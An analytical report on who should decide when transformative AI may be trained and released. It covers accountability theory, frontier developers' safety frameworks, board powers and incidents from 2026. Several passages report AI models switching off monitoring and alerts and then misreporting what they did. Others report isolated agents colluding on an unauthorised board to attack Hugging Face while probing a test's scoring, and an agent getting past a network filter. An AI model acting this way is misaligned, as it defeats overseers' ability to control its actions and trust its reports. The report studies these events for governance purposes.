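# Who should decide when society is ready for transformative AI

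## What is being decided, and what does it mean to be accountable for it?

Transformative artificial intelligence is AI that would change economies and societies about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term describes an effect on the world and leaves open what kind of machine would produce it, which could be quite unlike a human mind. *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, a 2022 article from Our World in Data, contrasts it with human-level AI, a machine able to do the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Some researchers prefer a numerical definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, sets the threshold at software that raises growth in gross world product to between 20% and 30% a year. At that rate the world economy would double in two and a half to four years, compared with about 23 years at 3% growth.

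Defining transformative AI by its effects is a problem for anyone who has to decide in advance. Engineers can test what a model does, but whether it will transform a society depends on how firms, governments and criminals use it, and that may become clear only after the model is released.

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI systems. In the United States in 2026, the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January AI was already doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, put the share in most other businesses at 20% to 40%. Developers now run models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and do not always know what the agents are doing.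 *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission months earlier without the company noticing. World output is growing far more slowly than 20% a year, so transformative AI has not arrived by Cotra's measure.

### Five decisions inside the word "ready"

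Readiness means that both the AI system and the society that receives it meet the conditions for going ahead, whatever those conditions turn out to be. But a company may make five separate decisions to go ahead between the start of a model's training and the point when people outside the company hold its weights. The weights are the billions of numerical values that a large number of chips adjust during training until the model performs well, and whoever holds them can run the model.

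| Decision | What changes | What the company can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | A new model, with abilities nobody has measured yet, comes into existence | It can halt the run and delete the weights. The money is gone, and the staff keep what they learned. |
| Using the model inside the company | Employees begin to rely on its work, including its work on the next model | It can switch the model off. Code and settings that the model changed stay changed until someone finds them. |
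| Releasing it to selected customers | Outsiders whom the company knows, and can watch, get access | It can cut off access. It cannot take back what customers made or learned. |
| Releasing it to everyone | Anyone with an account gets access, including people who mean harm | It can still withdraw the model from its own servers, but by then other businesses depend on it and rivals may have trained on its output. |
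| Publishing the weights | Anyone can copy the model, run it and strip out its safeguards | Almost nothing. Copies sit on machines that the company does not control. |

Publishing a model's weights is the only step a company cannot reverse, and many developers never publish the weights of their best models. If a thief copied the weights from a company's servers, the result would be much the same, even though the company had not decided to release them. Every step before publication therefore carries some risk of an irreversible outcome.

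Internal use is easy to overlook because no customer sees it. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving its models GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. While helping to repair systems, the models wrongly switched off security alerts and monitoring connections, then gave answers that did not match what they had done. The article also relays a report by The Information, an American technology publication, that chief executive Sam Altman told OpenAI employees at a staff meeting that the company could not let itself fall behind while it waited for everyone to agree on how to slow down. A company in that position may be able to withdraw a model but be very reluctant to do so.

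### Accountability and its neighbours

Being accountable for one of these decisions means having a duty to explain and justify it to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This condenses a definition from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which observed that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning, a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is the person or organisation that has to answer, and the forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a parliament, court, auditor or journalist.

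The actor first informs the forum about its conduct and gives reasons. The forum then asks questions, and may doubt both the facts and the reasons. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens includes consequences because the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. He counts a fine, a resignation, a damaged reputation, or a veto with which the forum blocks or amends the decision. Someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

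Suppose a developer publishes a 200-page safety report on a new model. Academics find a hole in one of the tests, newspapers write about it, and the company releases the model on the planned date. The bad press is a kind of informal consequence, but nobody had the standing to demand an answer or the power to delay the release. By Bovens's definition, the company was therefore barely accountable, despite how much it published. The accord that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has a similar gap, according to its critic Görgen, because it recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and names no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions.

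Transparency is a precondition of accountability, but information can be public without any particular forum having to examine it. Responsibility is a duty to take care of something, and a conscientious engineer can feel it keenly with nobody watching. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* makes a related distinction between accountability as a virtue, for which people praise an organisation, and accountability as a mechanism, through which someone can require the organisation to explain itself. Companies that describe themselves as accountable often mean the virtue, while the argument over who should decide on transformative AI is mostly about the mechanism. Liability is narrower still. It is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, usually for harm already done. A developer that took a reckless gamble but caused no harm may owe nobody damages, though it would still have to explain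 why it took the risk.

Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind, above all those of the European Union, so extending his definition to private firms requires an argument. Companies ordinarily answer to shareholders, customers and courts for what they sell. Researchers Abhishek Sharma and Monalisa point out in the Indian Express that voters can remove a government and litigants can challenge its laws, while frontier developers make similarly important decisions inside organisations that citizens cannot see into and can hardly influence. The case for extending the definition is strongest where the people who bear the risk never bought anything from the company or agreed to the risk.

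Accountability in Bovens's sense requires actors to explain their decisions afterwards, which is too late if nobody can reverse the decision. He allows for this in two ways. Actors who expect hard questions tend to adjust their plans beforehand, and a forum can demand the account early. Some parliaments require ministers to justify their position to a committee before they leave for negotiations in Brussels, and the committee may make them change it. Denmark's is especially active. A developer that had to defend a planned release to a body with a veto would be in roughly the same position as a Danish minister. The veto itself is a form of control, and it becomes part of an accountability arrangement when the developer must also give reasons and answer questions.

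It can also be hard to say who the actor is. One team runs the tests, another writes the report, an executive signs it, and investors want the product out by summer. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding accountable the organisation as a whole, its head on behalf of everyone, any member for the conduct of all, or each individual for their own part. With a frontier developer, the natural starting point is the organisation, because outsiders then don't have to work out who did what. But this leaves open whether any person will ever face consequences. The reverse is the problem of many eyes, in which several forums apply different standards to the same conduct, so that shareholders might punish a delay that a safety regulator would welcome.

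### The "adult" in charge

People who worry about the missing forum often say that AI needs an adult in the room, a phrase common in politics. The best-known earlier version of this idea in writing about AI is probably a passage near the end of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares humans facing an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of improvement in which machines far outstrip people, to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down gently, leave the room and "contact the nearest adult". But Bostrom writes that there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and one of them will surely press it just to see what happens. He adds that there is no "grown-up in sight" either.

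The passage is bleaker than the phrase people now take from it. Bostrom puts the whole of humanity among the children, so governments and scientists have no better claim to be the grown-up than companies do. Disarming one child would not be enough if the others kept their triggers. Elsewhere in the book he describes how a mature, politically unified civilisation could go slowly and put off dangerous technologies until it had improved its education and collective decision-making. He says humanity is neither unified nor, in the relevant sense, wise. Many readers would not want a single world authority even if one were available, which is a reason to be careful about how much of Bostrom's remedy to accept along with his diagnosis.

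Twelve years after Bostrom compared humanity to a child with a bomb, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared it to a teenager. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, recalls a film scene in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and finds it deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to use it. The change of age matters because Bostrom's child ought to put the bomb down, while Amodei calls the coming rite of passage inevitable. On that view the task is to get through it, which is also the more convenient conclusion for someone who is building the technology.

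Kahn called Amodei's essay as much a marketing message as a call to action, because Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it win business customers, though he did not think Amodei was insincere. The legal scholar Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recommended healthy scepticism for the same reason. He proposes laws that expire unless legislators renew them, rules that require regulators to gather data on what works, and intervention only against proven risks at the frontier. That last condition is poorly suited to irreversible decisions, because a risk may be proven only by the accident it causes.

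Amodei gives companies the role of the responsible adult, but with reservations. He told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with so much concentrated power, which he said had come about "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In June he proposed that government should be able to block or deter the deployment of models it considers too risky, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*. In the staff meeting that Huxiu describes, Altman considered three candidates: an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a merger of the leading laboratories, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop all the others. He leaned towards the first and rejected the third.

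Some people would let the AI itself decide. Critics call this "handoverism", and by November 2026 AI companies were quarrelling over it. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives elsewhere objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent systems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz took "top AI executives" to mean that the objection came largely from OpenAI, so Mills's report is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe. He also quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who has talked to a few of the people building AI. She told a reporter that some of them want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own, which fits Bostrom's comparison to a roomful of children.

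### Four requirements for the role

The word "adult" is flattering but means little until someone specifies what it requires. This report uses four requirements: knowledge of the system, independence from its developer, the power to stop the system, and a duty to answer to the people affected. The list is this report's own. It borrows from Bovens, but no statute or treaty sets it out in this form.

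The judge needs knowledge first, because it cannot question an explanation it cannot follow. It needs to know what the model can do, how its safeguards fail, and what the company is doing with it before release. It also needs to know about the outside world, such as how well hospitals or banks could withstand an attack, and a developer may know no more about this than anyone else. The forum post *What would adults in the room know about AI risk?* defines an idealised adult by the questions he or she could answer. It sets aside what such people would actually do, though much else depends on that.

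Bovens's definition of accountability does not require the forum to be independent. A company's board meets the definition because it can question the chief executive, judge the answers and dismiss the chief executive, yet its members may still profit from an early release. Independence is therefore a separate requirement. The judge should neither gain from a decision to go ahead nor depend on the developer for money, access or a future job. This requirement is hard to meet together with the first, because the people who know a frontier model best mostly work for the company that made it.

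Power to stop means a veto, the power to prevent or reverse a training run, an internal use or a release. When a body can use its veto matters as much as the veto's legal force. A body that could block only a release could not stop a company from training a model and using it internally, and a body that could act only after the weights were public would have effectively no power.

The fourth requirement is that whoever judges the developer must also be accountable. An authority strong enough to halt a frontier developer can make bad decisions too. It might forbid a useful system out of caution or approve a dangerous one as a favor to a friend. Bovens describes parliamentary government as a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament and parliament to voters, so each middle link is a forum for the one below it and an actor before the one above. Putting an AI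 system in charge would break such a chain, because there is no settled way to make it explain itself or face consequences. So would a panel of distinguished experts whom no one could dismiss. A candidate may also meet a requirement for one decision and fail it for another. For example, a regulator with full power to forbid a public release may not know that a training run has begun.

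## Who decides today, and how have those decisions gone?

In the United States, developers make all five decisions themselves, from starting a training run to publishing the weights. The government has occasionally stepped in afterwards. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public launch, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. No public authority had to approve the launch.

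Each of the largest companies decides under its own frontier safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The companies still write the rules that the state holds them to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

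### From test results to a signature

At Anthropic, the final decision belongs to Amodei, the chief executive, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the company's framework. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, internal specialists first assess the models and draft a Risk Report, which covers what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues look for weak points in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. Amodei and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The board of directors and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receive the report after both have approved it.

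The one exception is marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for a developer's argument that its model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. This gives each of them a veto where the company's reasoning is most likely to be self-serving. However, someone has to judge whether the argument played a major role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

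Because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, it releases many models between them. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the risks are significantly higher. Employees could therefore work with such a model for weeks before the public hears of it. At least 200 employees must see the full Risk Report, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

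The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give people without a financial stake some control over Anthropic's leaders. Its five trustees can select and remove a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority, according to a 2023 forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Another copy of the post gives a four-year deadline for that majority, which would be 2027. The first trustees included the heads of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Evidence Action, a development charity. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval (Anthropic, 2026).

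Choosing directors is a slow way to influence a release. The trustees would have to appoint people willing to confront the chief executive, and those people would then have to act in time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post argued that Anthropic's board could lawfully dismiss the chief executive even at great cost to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The commenter still doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice.

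OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject those recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and must have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and must have safeguards while still in development.

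OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. The severe harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. It also commits to recording why it accepted a risk and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons, which would help anyone examining the decision later. But the document gives no figure for an acceptable probability of harm, and says only that OpenAI "may" seek the views of outside experts.

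OpenAI is changing these arrangements. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. CTech, citing the Financial Times, reported the same month that OpenAI was dividing its Preparedness team's work among other groups. The team had planned for extreme scenarios. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the change would bring safety and model development closer together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. It says the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" review and oversee these decisions, so it is unclear which decisions reach either of them.

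Less is public about Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, internal councils, such as one on AGI safety, could approve the company's response when a model neared a dangerous capability. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and commission an independent audit.

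### How much power does a board have?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any other body at the three companies. In September 2024, Peters reported for The Verge in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* that it would become an independent board committee with authority to delay launches. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Altman left it. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a forum post from April 2025, noted that the company had not named the members of the Safety Advisory Group, though outsiders knew who oversaw the group's advice.

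In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee's power a condition of a corporate restructuring. OpenAI began as a non-profit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation. Delaware had a say because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California because it is based there, since state attorneys general supervise charitable assets. They did not block the plan, but they secured several commitments:

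- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must disregard shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
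- OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to this structure, in court if necessary. They do not get a vote on any particular model.

The events of November 2023 suggest that formal power may not be enough to make a decision last. On the 17th, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so and had no obligation to investors, but it gave the public almost no further explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in 2024 that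 the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors learned of OpenAI's most important product too late to veto it. They also depended on staff whose shares would have lost much of their value if the company collapsed. Halting one release is a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive, so the Safety and Security Committee might find its power easier to use. Even so, it would face the same employees and investors, and it would need to explain itself better than the 2023 board did.

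### Promises that depend on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

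Its reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company would leave the others' models just as dangerous. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop.

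Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if it has, or is about to have, what it calls a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise covers the more likely situation in which several companies have similar capabilities and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic clarified in April that it is free to pause in that situation, but it has not promised to.

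OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, under which OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, which its reviewers called a "moving goalpost". Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that when companies measure their risk against competitors' risk, standards can fall across the whole industry.

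### How outsiders score the rules

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They drew the criteria from established practice in aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries. The four groups of criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who is in charge. The researchers scored each company on each criterion, quoting its framework and suggesting an improvement, for a total of 780 scores.

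Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could have avoided much of the gap by adopting practices already in use. The gap was widest on who is in charge, where copying the best practice would have earned 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a role resembling a chief risk officer. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

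The study measured what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and it checked whether a commitment existed more than whether it was a good one. Nuclear power is also a demanding comparison for an industry a few years old. The study appeared in 2025, so its scores do not reflect Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 or OpenAI's newer documents. However, most frameworks said that the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The industry's youth does not easily explain these gaps, because companies could settle both points without new science.

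The Future of Life Institute's index covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

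| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
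| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The existential safety column covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. The institute advised OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the institute argues for stricter control of AI, so a sceptic could reasonably discount the exact numbers. Still, SaferAI used a different method and also ranked Anthropic first, with a poor mark. Both groups found that companies were vague about who could stop a model.

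### Three models in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks that exploited them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. This evidence came from Anthropic's own researchers. A successor with safeguards, Fable 5, became publicly available in June.

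This is probably the clearest case of a developer giving up an immediate commercial opportunity for safety, but Anthropic's framework seems to have played little part in the decision. The July version has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage important work, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks. The policy allows the company's leaders to be more cautious than it requires, so they could hold the model back, but it would not have stopped different leaders from releasing it.

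OpenAI did apply its framework to GPT-6 Astra. In early August the company said that, based on its tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

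Two days later OpenAI began to release it, first to a limited set of organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. OpenAI deserves some credit for giving its own model the highest rating while the evidence was still coming in. But a Critical rating only determines how strong the safeguards must be, and under the framework OpenAI's leadership decides whether they are strong enough. Outside testers could inform that decision, but the framework did not require OpenAI to wait for their agreement.

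OpenAI made the opposite choice about the next version. In late September Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In a post on 18 November, OpenAI said it had held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. The evidence was again internal. The decision appears to have rested on the model's behaviour as well as its capabilities, which distinguishes it from the Mythos Preview decision. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI may have had both safety and commercial reasons to hold it back.

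### Who says that a threshold has been crossed?

A framework has little effect if the company can't tell when a model has reached one of its thresholds. Anthropic had this difficulty with automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold in its policy, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy.

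One version of the current threshold is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that AI plausibly helped to cause. At double the rate, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9 times a year. Because yearly gains multiply, doubling the rate would raise that to 9 times 9, or 81 times.

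Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. Staff had been discussing whether it would count if AI sped up research a great deal but other obstacles slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it would not, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration and a level trend might simply continue. But the change also made the threshold harder to reach, shortly before the company had to decide whether it had been reached.

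METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, later examined private data from Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions, which Anthropic justified by saying that the evidence could help other developers.

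Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, made its next two announcements in filings to the American securities regulator. On 2 November it warned that it might soon reach the research threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news article. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company said that the model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other the direction of the company's research.

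Anthropic's promises about external review and about delaying when it is ahead apply to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one the company concludes has crossed the threshold. A company-wide finding based on future models may therefore not trigger those duties for any current model. But if Anthropic had only wanted to avoid obligations, it could have waited, and it announced the finding just before its shares went on sale.

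### What OpenAI knew about its own agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face and the public therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

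METR published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on a real company. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and their main aim seems to have been to understand how its scoring program worked.

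OpenAI responded by pausing two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it was preparing for release and keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The company also acknowledged that its earlier safety assumptions had not been strong enough. It now cuts its training systems off from the internet and has its strongest models try to break out of them.

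The new controls failed at least once. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models. The unnoticed visits to government websites came to light the same month. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working on a framework to put this into practice.

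On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. As at OpenAI, the harm came before any public release.

### Weighing restraint against failure

A later decision by Anthropic is further evidence of restraint. Soon after the company's shares began trading in November, Amodei announced that it would delay pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to improve the protection of its weights and its standards for alignment (how reliably a model pursues its developers' intended aims), and it moved dozens of employees to security and monitoring work. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the share price rose 8%.

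Together with the Mythos Preview decision, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's pauses, this is a stronger record of caution than you would expect if developers only chased revenue. The companies acted at several stages, including before training, when outsiders have almost no influence. They also acted quickly and on evidence that nobody else had.

In each of these cases, though, the company chose when to stop and when to start again. The delays lasted weeks or months, and none of the companies has yet had to accept a lasting loss to a rival. The rise in Anthropic's share price suggests that its delay cost investors little, or even reassured them. These episodes therefore can't show what a company would do if waiting meant losing its position for good. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have left themselves room to relax their commitments in that situation.

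The failures are limited evidence too. The Hugging Face attack showed that OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing during a test. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's decisions to release models were wrong, since the agents got out of a research system before any release. An outside regulator might also have missed the messages between the agents. And no one can count the accidents that the companies' precautions prevented.

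The public record is also selective. Companies announce the models they hold back, while a reckless release that causes no visible harm looks the same as a careful one. The most informative cases would be those in which executives went ahead despite internal reviewers' objections. Under Anthropic's policy, internal criticism of a Risk Report goes to the board and the Trust, but the company does not have to publish it.

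## What would show that society is ready?

In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned as OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI disbanded his team at the same time. Obsolete's article *End of an Era* quotes him as saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that "the world is also not ready". He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to dispute this. He added that it was a different question whether the company and the world were on track to be ready in time.

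Either of Brundage's two claims could be true without the other. Readiness includes both model safety, which concerns the AI system and its safeguards, and societal preparedness, which concerns laws, defences, institutions and people outside the company. Brundage's definition of readiness covers governing AI systems as well as developing and deploying them, and a company cannot do all of the governing, however well it tests its systems.

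### A safe model in an unprepared world

Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, shows how one of the two parts can be present without the other. When Anthropic described the model's hacking abilities, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the company kept their details secret. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, got access to the model, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. In May, Anthropic warned of an interim period in which flaws were "rapidly discovered and slowly patched".

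Suppose such a model passes every safety test. It refuses to help criminals, it stays within its instructions, and nobody can steal its weights. Hospitals and power companies would still be running the flawed software, and the next developer to build a model with the same abilities may be less careful. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Writing a patch does not end the danger either, because Mythos Preview could also turn publicly known flaws into working attacks on anyone who had not installed the fix.

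The evidence on how quickly defenders are catching up is mixed. Anthropic reported that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had found only 217 fixes for thousands of reported flaws. His count came seven months into Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with defenders. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that, so the count must leave out at least some repairs that partners made themselves.

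Figures from HackerOne, whose platform companies use to handle reports of security flaws, help explain the disagreement. Its chief executive wrote in TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings* that security teams on the platform had roughly halved their time to fix a critical flaw within a year, while their backlog of such flaws grew nearly 29-fold. HackerOne benefits from concern about backlogs, but the two figures are compatible. A team that goes from fixing 10 flaws a week to 20 still falls behind if reports rise from 10 a week to 60.

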